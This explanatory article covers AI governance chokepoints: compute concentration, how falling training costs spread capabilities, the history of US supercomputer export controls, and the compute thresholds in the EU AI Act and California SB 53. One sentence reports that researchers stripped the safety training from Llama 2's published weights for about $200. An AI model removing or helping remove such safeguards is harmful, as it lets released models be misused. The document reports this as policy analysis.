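# AI governance chokepoints and how long they will last as capabilities spread

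## What a governance chokepoint is and how AI capabilities spread

An AI governance chokepoint is a point that AI development or use must pass through, held by so few actors that a government can observe or control it. Four matter most at present. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability available. The specialised chips they use come from a supply chain in which some steps have a single supplier. A large training run costs more than most organisations can pay. The developers keep many of their best models on their own servers, so anyone who wants to use one has to go through the developer. All four depend on the current state of the industry, and any of them could change.

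Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes the term "chokepoint" from Farrell and Newman's 2019 work on economic power between states. They described two things a state can do when it has jurisdiction over a central node in a global network. It can deny rivals access (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from whatever flows through the node (the panopticon effect). AI governance draws on both, since a government that can monitor a training run gains information even if it cannot stop the run.

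Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are first trained and then run. In training, computers process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it does its task well. The weights are stored in a file that anyone with suitable computers can copy and run. Running the trained model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Running one copy of a trained model takes far less computing power, perhaps a few dozen chips. An open-weight model is one whose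 weights anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall them.

Some chokepoints are tighter than others. Akimitsu's working paper measures each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, scores 4,174 with three suppliers. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, scores 8,100. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newer way of printing chip patterns with light, scores 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. The frontier-model score is based on usage, and a firm can sell a lot of AI without being able to train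 a frontier model, so the index probably understates how few frontier developers there are. Even so, hardware looks like the tighter chokepoint. It is also harder for any one government to use, because much of the supply is abroad or controlled by other states. Akimitsu concludes that export controls and industrial policy must do what competition law cannot.

### Why computing power became the preferred lever

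The fullest case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms, talent and computing power, or "compute", and ask which of these a government could actually get hold of. They rate each input, and the trained model that results, on four properties:

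| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because it is big. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the data centre around it needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse it to others, and one person's use of it leaves less for the next. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once the paper describing it is online, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their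 speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of how talented a research team is. The supply of compute is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using ASML's machines, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre GPU design.

Another attraction is that a government would need to regulate only a small share of the chips produced. The same authors estimate that data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A rule about them would not affect phones, cars or games consoles.

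A government can use a lever of this kind in three ways. It can gain visibility, for example by requiring companies to report large training runs or cloud providers to identify their biggest customers. It can allocate computing power, through export controls that keep chips from a rival or public computing centres that give academics a share. And it can enforce rules, for example by having a provider cut off a developer that breaks a safety rule, or by requiring several parties to consent before a very large run can start. Some of these measures exist, and others need hardware that nobody has yet built. The nineteen authors disagree about which measures are desirable, and they warn that the same powers could be used for surveillance or to concentrate control in a few hands.

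Compute is also only partly visible. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, so a government depends on the owner or customer to report that. The case for governing compute is also weaker for inference, because someone who already has a model's weights can run a few copies on modest equipment, probably without an inspector noticing. This is why Sastry and colleagues want oversight of development as well as use.

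Controlling compute works best when a given capability requires a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when large training runs have to happen in large data centres. Long-run trends are weakening all three conditions. How much this matters depends on what happens to capabilities as training gets cheaper.

### What happens when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues built a simple framework to answer this, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) later published a shorter version at a peer-reviewed conference. Its central quantity is compute efficiency, the rate at which money spent on training turns into performance. Two things determine it. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given number of operations. In the formal version the second function acts on the output of the first:

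performance = A(H(investment))

where H converts dollars into operations and A converts operations into performance. For the cost of reaching a fixed level, the two gains multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and better algorithms need only a third as many, the same result costs a sixth of what it did. Real declines have been much steeper at times: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, ImageNet, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

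When compute efficiency rises, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys more performance (the performance effect). People who worry about proliferation tend to have the access effect in mind, and people who worry about monopoly the performance effect, but both effects come from the same improvement.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are academics, hobbyists and small collectives. Each group would gain some "Capability X" once it reached a certain level of performance.

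In an invented example, the large investor has $100 million to spend on a training run, the secondary actor has $1 million and the hobbyist has $10,000. Capability X would cost $10 billion at first, which none of them can afford, but the cost falls a hundredfold each period. After one period X costs $100 million and the large investor gets it. The secondary actor gets it after two periods, when it costs $1 million, and the hobbyist after three, when it costs $10,000. X spreads without anyone raising a budget or leaking a secret. But the large investor's $100 million also buys more each period, and by the third it is ten thousand times what X requires.

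So the leader can stay ahead even as all the capabilities it once had to itself spread. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz apply this to harmful abilities such as finding security flaws or helping to design a pathogen. By the time a secondary actor reaches dangerous capability X, the leader has already reached Y, which is more dangerous. They call the time between X's first appearance and its wide availability a critical period. It is also called the adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare.

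"Control over AI" can therefore mean control over the newest capabilities or control over a particular capability. A government that supervises the few largest developers may keep control over the newest capabilities for as long as those take the most compute. But its control over any particular capability, including a dangerous one, is temporary from the day that capability appears. Sastry and colleagues similarly note that the compute needed for a GPT-4-level model falls over time, while the compute needed for frontier models rises. A rule that works well for overseeing frontier models may be no use for controlling a particular capability.

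Which kind of control matters more depends on the harm. If an attacker needs only a fixed level of skill, another company's much better model does little to reduce the danger unless it supplies a defence. In cybersecurity, a better model might do so by finding flaws before attackers do. In biotechnology, Heim and Pilz think the attacker may keep the advantage even against superior models.

### Whether the leaders' advantage lasts

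A leader can lose its advantage on tasks that have a performance ceiling, a level beyond which improvement is impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved them very little since. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else, so followers catch up. The leader then no longer has a better model, though it may still keep customers through habit or integration with its other products.

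Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns could have a similar effect across the board. They compare a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 for ever. Their yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, which they take from a published scaling law:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

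Here C is effective training compute and 1.7 is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. Each doubling of C removes only about a tenth of the remaining loss above the floor. The rich developer's improvements therefore shrink as it nears the floor, while cheaper chips and better algorithms help the meek one catch up. With these parameters, the gap between them peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

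Loss may not be the right measure, however, and some of the same researchers have since qualified the result. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That function grows so slowly that squaring the compute adds only about 0.7 to it, and many natural measures grow faster. In their example, one software engineer checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so the cheap model eventually becomes as good for her as the expensive one. Another wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish at a tolerable error rate, and he will continue to see a difference between the models.

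This complicates policy because the same ability can look bounded or unbounded depending on how one scores it. If skill in synthetic biology is bounded by the measure that matters, Fogelson and colleagues expect it to spread to many people; if not, a few wealthy actors will probably keep the best of it. The theorems also describe a limit in infinite time, so they don't show how soon any of this would happen. Gundlach and colleagues had limited data, and the results were mixed. The gap between the best models overall and models at a fixed price of use had narrowed quickly, but when they instead held model size fixed, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. A ceiling on an ability is therefore a reason to doubt that control at the frontier will last indefinitely, but it doesn't help much in predicting when that control will end.

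### Three simplifications, and the one that open weights break

In their framework, Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's investment stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that each actor has only the capabilities of the models it trains itself. They then relax each assumption in turn.

Investment has not been constant, as the jump in cost from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shows. When leaders spend more, they pull further ahead and reach new capabilities sooner. But a given capability still gets cheaper for everyone else, so its adaptation buffer may not be any longer than before.

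Developers also benefit unequally from efficiency gains. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy slows the access effect, at least until employees change jobs or others make the same discovery.

The assumption that actors train their own models fails in the opposite direction, since they can also use models trained by others. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can cut users off. A thief who copies the weights escapes these controls, and so does everyone else once a developer publishes them. Pilz and colleagues describe the spread that follows publication as full and irreversible. A follower then has to pay only to run the model, which costs a small fraction of what training it does.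 In the invented example, publication in the first period would give the hobbyist Capability X two periods early.

Safeguards built into a model offer limited protection once its weights are public. Sastry and colleagues recount that Meta tested Llama 2 Chat for safety before releasing the weights in 2023, and researchers then removed the safety training with $200 and a single GPU. After a release like this, the length of the buffer depends mainly on how soon any one developer with a comparable model decides to publish it, rather than on how fast training gets cheaper. Fogelson and colleagues say this delay is often less than a year.

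## How US export controls on supercomputers stopped working

One US control on computing hardware has already weakened. From the early 1990s, companies needed a government licence to export computers above a set speed to certain countries. Officials raised that speed almost a thousandfold in ten years, and in 2006 they changed the unit used to measure it. The controls weakened mainly because ordinary computers got better. Nothing like the release of open weights played a part, since a supercomputer can't be posted online.

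### MTOPS and the country tiers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through a committee called CoCom. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, traces the supercomputer rules to a 1984 agreement with Japan, the main rival to American makers. The agreement at first covered a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

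MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated it from a machine's hardware specification, using the speed of each processing element, the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside the machine. The figure was easy to calculate and check because nobody had to run a program, but it didn't account for memory size or how well the machine suited a particular job.

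In January 1996 the Clinton administration began to vary the performance limit by destination. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes four tiers. Tier 1 (Western Europe, Japan, Canada and a few others) needed no licence. Tier 2, which included South America and South-East Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered the countries that worried officials most among those still allowed to buy, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could expect a refusal.

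| Date | Licence level (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
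| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The first two levels appear in both accounts, and the rest come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) confirms the October 2000 figure, and the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) confirms the 85,000 figure. The 2001 rule also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1.

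On average, the control level doubled about once a year. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for sale to any buyer in China in 1996. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete before the 195 MTOPS level entered the regulations.

### A test for whether a control can work

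Goodman and colleagues concluded that any such threshold makes sense only if three premises hold. First, there must be important military problems that a country cannot solve properly without a very fast computer. Second, some country of concern must have the science and the armed forces to use the answers. Third, the computers must have features that let a government control who gets them. The study left the second premise largely to foreign-policy and intelligence officials and quantified the other two.

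Let L be the performance of the most powerful computer that a government cannot keep from the countries it worries about, whether they buy it abroad or build it themselves. This is the limit of controllability. Let A be the minimum performance required by the least demanding important application that still lies above L. A workable threshold T then has to satisfy

L < T ≤ A

If the threshold is set below L, the government burdens exporters for nothing, because it is trying to control computers that it cannot control. Setting the threshold above A gives away an application that the government could have protected. If no important application lies above L, there is no reason to have a threshold. The same is true if L reaches the level of the fastest computers in existence, because the government then has nothing left to control.

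To find A, the researchers asked engineers for the smallest machine that could still do the job, since the one they had was often much bigger than necessary. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189 MTOPS mainframe, but its senior computational scientists thought 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. Designing the F-22 fighter took a 958 MTOPS Cray. The two traditional reasons for the controls, nuclear weapons and codebreaking, no longer supported a threshold, because American scientists had designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, and a codebreaker can divide the search for a key among many small computers.

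Some applications did need more computing power. One group, which included developing acoustic sensors and processing images from a type of radar, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. The US armed services used Cray machines of 10,625 MTOPS for that forecasting.

In mid-1995 L was about 4,200, so any threshold between that and 7,000 was defensible. The authors expected L to reach 4,800 in 1996, which would narrow the range a little, and 7,600 in 1997, which would be enough for part of the first group of applications. The government would then have to give up controlling those and move its threshold towards 10,000. The authors expected L to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would be enough for the second group too. A few applications would still be out of reach, such as processing the data from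 a planned towed sonar array, which needed at least 120,000. The premises therefore held in 1995, but the authors conjectured that most military applications were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000.

The threshold in 1995 was 1,500, far below L. According to Georgia Tech's listing for *Building on the Basics*, the study became much of the basis for the changes President Clinton announced that October. The new civilian threshold for Tier 3 was 7,000, the top of the range the study supported. The military threshold was 2,000, still less than half of L. It could make a sale to a weapons laboratory illegal, but by the study's reasoning it could not reliably prevent the laboratory from getting a machine of that speed.

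The estimate of L is probably better than the estimate of A. Goodman and colleagues had about three months and could interview the people behind only a fraction of some 700 defence applications. Those people were also Americans with plenty of hardware. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that scientists with poorer machines may write more efficient programs. If so, some applications had already fallen below the limit without Washington knowing.

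### Why the limit rose

Most of the rise came from the market for workstations, powerful desktop computers used by engineers. A new processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only personal computers and workstations sold in large enough numbers to recover that cost. So supercomputer makers increasingly bought the same processors and joined many of them together. Workstation makers began joining processors together too in 1992, and within three years the performance of their multiprocessor machines had grown about a hundredfold.

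These machines were hard to track because they were numerous, sold through other firms and easy to upgrade; their speed mattered little. Silicon Graphics, an American workstation maker, had several thousand of its Challenge computers in the field by 1995 and sold them through a large network of other firms. In 1994 one model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A customer could buy the small version, which needed no special licence, and later plug in more processor boards without contacting the company. Makers' estimates of how many installed machines were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Supercomputers that needed liquid cooling and resident engineers had not presented these problems.

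Older models were also harder to control because their owners resold them. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its first shipment, by which time a second-hand market had formed. They conceded that one year might be more accurate for some models, since 70 to 90% of a model's lifetime sales often came within the first two years.

Western industry, more than foreign makers, set the limit of controllability. India had a Cray from 1986, but the safeguards on it kept most Indian scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with this, Indian engineers built their own machine, the Param 8600, from commercially available processors, and by 1995 more than 30 Param systems were running in India and abroad. China and Russia also built parallel computers, increasingly from Western processors. But by the mid-1990s, all three countries could buy workstations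 that were faster than the machines they could build.

Clusters, groups of separate computers linked by a network to work on one problem, raised the limit further. The 1995 study left them out of its calculation of L because their performance varied so much by task. They were good at breaking codes, which can be divided into independent pieces. They were poor at running weather models, because each part of the calculation depends constantly on its neighbours and the networks of the time were too slow. In one trial that the study cites, up to sixteen workstations took four times as long to run such a model as a single-processor Cray, despite having slightly more theoretical power in total. But the study warned that networks and software were improving quickly and that the MTOPS formula had no approved way of rating a cluster.

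### What the auditors found

Enforcement was already poor. In 1997 American-made computers were found at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and with a military user in China, all exported without a licence. According to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), these cases led Congress to require exporters to notify the government before such sales. Congress also required officials to check on machines after delivery. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that China allowed no such checks until 1998, and that by January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

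In December 2000 GAO went further and called the whole system ineffective. *Export Controls* (2000) gives clustering as the main reason. The rules covered individual machines, so a country could link many slower, unrestricted ones until together they exceeded the limit. Yet three months later GAO also criticised the government for relaxing the rules. *Export Controls* (2001) says the White House had not adequately justified raising the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, because its report to Congress had not covered all the militarily significant uses of computers at that speed.

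The two findings are compatible. GAO criticized the relaxation because officials had looked at what was on sale but had never properly worked out what they needed to protect. In the terms of the 1995 test, they kept updating L but neglected A. Even L was open to dispute, because the government justified its changes by calling computers "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and the law defined neither term.

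The 2002 level of 190,000 MTOPS matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, a type of machine the administration expected to become common. GAO later found that it had not, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. Of ten companies surveyed, only Unisys had one, and the auditors thought the government had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry. In this case, at least, officials seem to have given up control before the technology forced them to.

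The procedure for changing the threshold was also slow. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least once a year, but a 1997 law required the president to send Congress a justification and then wait six months before raising the computer speed at which exporters had to notify the government. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them, as the law required.

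### A new unit in 2006

By then MTOPS was widely seen as a bad measure, but there was little agreement on a replacement. McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise the options. GAO considered counting processors, but the industry had no single definition of a processor. Another option was to restrict the switches and cables that join computers into clusters, but other countries also sold most of these. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no measure would work and that the government should drop the controls.

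In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of exporting countries that had succeeded CoCom, agreed on a new formula for computer speed called adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The US Bureau of Industry and Security adopted it on 24 April 2006 in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulation relies on. Critics objected that it replaced one measure of theoretical speed with another.

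Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* records that the president reported another increase in the performance threshold to Congress in June 2016, under the same 1997 law. The original ambition of keeping powerful computing out of a rival's hands was gone. The rules still covered the fastest machines, but the range below them that anyone could buy or assemble grew every year.

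### Whether the controls were worth having

The case that export controls on supercomputers worked during the Cold War is fairly strong. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer, and they judged the policy effective "beyond reasonable expectations". The most powerful computer that the Soviet Union put into series production, in the mid-1980s, had a peak of 94 million operations per second, while the American Cray-1 had reached 160 million in the 1970s. Export controls don't explain the whole gap, because the Soviet electronics industry was weak in its own right, and nobody has separated the two causes. But denying imports does the most harm when a country's own industry is weak.

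The benefit of the controls after 1992 is harder to see. A leaky control can still be useful if it forces the other side to pay more, wait longer and do without the maker's support. The 1995 study argued, for instance, that limits on computing would not stop a country from building its first nuclear weapon but could slow work on more advanced ones. It also argued that this penalty shrank quickly once a machine fell below L. Buyers of a workstation designed to run for years without the maker's help lost very little.

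The cost of the controls may have been modest too. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the United States sold China $780 million of computers and components in 2004, about 3% of its exports of such goods. Most of the relaxation had already happened by then, so the figure is weak evidence about sales lost earlier, but it suggests that the industry's warnings about its competitiveness deserved some scepticism. The restrictions had a different drawback in India, where they helped to create a new supplier.

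### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The chips in AI data centres are a separate product, unlike the processors in the parallel computers of the 1990s, so officials can restrict them without restricting the mass market. This difference matters more than the one usually cited, which is that AI chips come from far fewer places. Manufacturing is more concentrated now, as the previous section showed with ASML and TSMC, but supply was concentrated in the 1990s too. Almost every processor used in parallel computers came from an American company or from a foreign firm with a licence for an American design. This was little help to the government, because the same processors went into products that sold in huge numbers through dealers all over the world.

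Clustering does not defeat controls on AI chips the way it defeated MTOPS limits on computers. Goodman and colleagues observed that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable component. Workstation clusters had no such component, but the chips in an AI cluster may be one, which is why current export rules apply to chips, while the old rules applied to whole computers. China's progress in making its own chips could undo this advantage, as could methods of training a model on ordinary hardware in many places.

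Demand for computing power has also changed. The number of calculations needed for a given aircraft design or weather forecast tended to fall as programmers found better methods, while L rose towards it. More demanding applications appeared, but after the Cold War many defence programmes could not afford the largest machines and used cheaper ones near the limit. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, spend more on each generation of models. As long as they do, A for the newest models can rise along with L, and a threshold between the two may remain workable for longer than it did in the 1990s.

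The cost of training an AI model to reach an existing capability still falls over time, as the F-22's computing requirement did. Fixed numbers in rules, including the compute thresholds in today's AI laws, will therefore need regular revision, which the MTOPS limits seldom received on time.

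## Training-compute thresholds in law and the falling cost of training

Two laws now in force use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10^26. Neither number has changed since lawmakers adopted it, although training a model to any given level of capability takes less compute every year.

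### What crossing a threshold means

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the developer's resulting duties: evaluate the model, attack it in tests to find weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft.

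Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of expecting to reach it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that, according to the Commission's guidelines, large training runs need so much planning that developers can usually tell in advance whether they will reach it. A compute threshold can therefore alert officials to a run before it starts, which a test of the finished model cannot do.

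The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release.

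California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are broad, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, update it annually and report their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen summarises. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, according to the National Law Review.

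The third threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in California's law and appears in China's 2026 draft export controls.

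### Why nobody has changed the numbers

The EU made its threshold easy to revise. The Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Revision is harder in California, where lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the threshold by regulation from the bill, according to an official California Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, but the legislature decides whether to make them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

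France and Germany wanted the EU threshold raised to spare their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (The Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*) but left the 10^25 presumption in place.

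The compute threshold should rise if it is meant to track the leading developers, and fall if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability. Ansari reports that a study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising it to 10^26. The study, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also proposed regular reviews.

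### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually express progress in algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which the training compute for a fixed capability falls each year. They also use it to calculate a model's effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP the year before.

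The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year, close to this example. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) still used it as the current rate. But the estimate's data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

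A researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the later evidence in a newsletter post. His rough guess was that the true rate is around tenfold, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The error bars on the published estimates he reviewed ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

The estimates vary this much partly because they require the training compute, release date and capability of many models, and companies often keep their compute secret. Benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, also become too easy within a few years, so few of them cover a long period. Some researchers fit a statistical model to all the data, but they must assume how compute, time and capability are related. In an earlier paper, the Epoch author assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this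 assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Other researchers pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the least compute needed to reach it falls. This rate, called catch-up, is the more relevant one for a legal threshold. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leaders' outputs (distillation). For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, scored on an average of ten benchmarks, the median fall in compute is about 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the better-supported capability levels is close to 60-fold a year.

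Two of the models in that calculation, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, seem to be poor starting points. Their developers are widely thought to have used more compute to make up for weaker algorithms, which made the next model to match them look unusually efficient. Leaving both out lowers the average annual fall from about 60-fold to 44-fold, but the median stays at 16-fold. The small amount of data is a bigger problem. Each trend is based on only two to eight models, and one trend implies an implausible 30,000-fold fall per year, which raises the average. Recent models may also have been trained more specifically for the benchmarks. The median is therefore more reliable than the average, but it is still very uncertain.

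### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, the methods used for DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024 would be about a million times as efficient as those used for GPT-2 nearly six years earlier. The Epoch author found this hard to believe because the two models are built in broadly similar ways. He thinks better training data explain part of the apparent gain. Another part may come from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones.

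The main evidence for this is an experimental study he discusses, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. It compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Most of the total gain came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The study estimates that efficiency at 10^23 FLOP improved only about 2.2-fold a year, but its experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

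If the finding holds at larger scales, leading developers gain more from a new method than small ones do, whereas Pilz and colleagues assumed in their basic framework that everyone gains equally. Part of the measured progress would also depend on training runs continuing to grow. A hobbyist would then wait longer for a dangerous capability than the headline rates suggest.

### How long a capability stays expensive

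Suppose that some capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the time until 10^24 FLOP is enough is

years = log(100) / log(g)

The dollar cost falls faster because hardware also improves. At the rate Barnett cites, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, so the cost of the run falls by a factor of about 1.3 × g a year.

| Fall in compute per year | Basis for the rate | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until the cost falls a hundredfold |
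|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Scale-dependence study | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 6-fold | Illustrative middle value | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch author's guess | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 16-fold | Catch-up, median | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The disagreement about rates affects timing less than it first seems to. A rate of sixtyfold a year is twenty times a rate of threefold, but it shortens the wait for a given reduction in training compute by only a factor of about four. At threefold a year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $1 million after 4.2 years, including a further threefold fall in hardware prices over that time.

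A threshold stops covering the capability well before then. If the capability needs barely more than 10^26 FLOP today, the next developer with a slightly better method can reach it without crossing California's threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers the capability for another 2.1 years if the required compute falls threefold a year, but for only about seven months if it falls sixtyfold a year.

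The example assumes that the rate stays constant and that followers can obtain the new methods and data. It also assumes that those methods work as well at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26, which the scale-dependence study gives some reason to doubt. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of data, which make a small developer's first attempt more expensive. Finally, it assumes that nobody publishes the weights of a model with the capability, since publication would end the wait immediately.

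### Capability gains after training

The thresholds also miss improvements made after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these non-model gains and describe three that already matter. They want to supplement the current rules rather than replace them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, part of a company that the EU rules cover.

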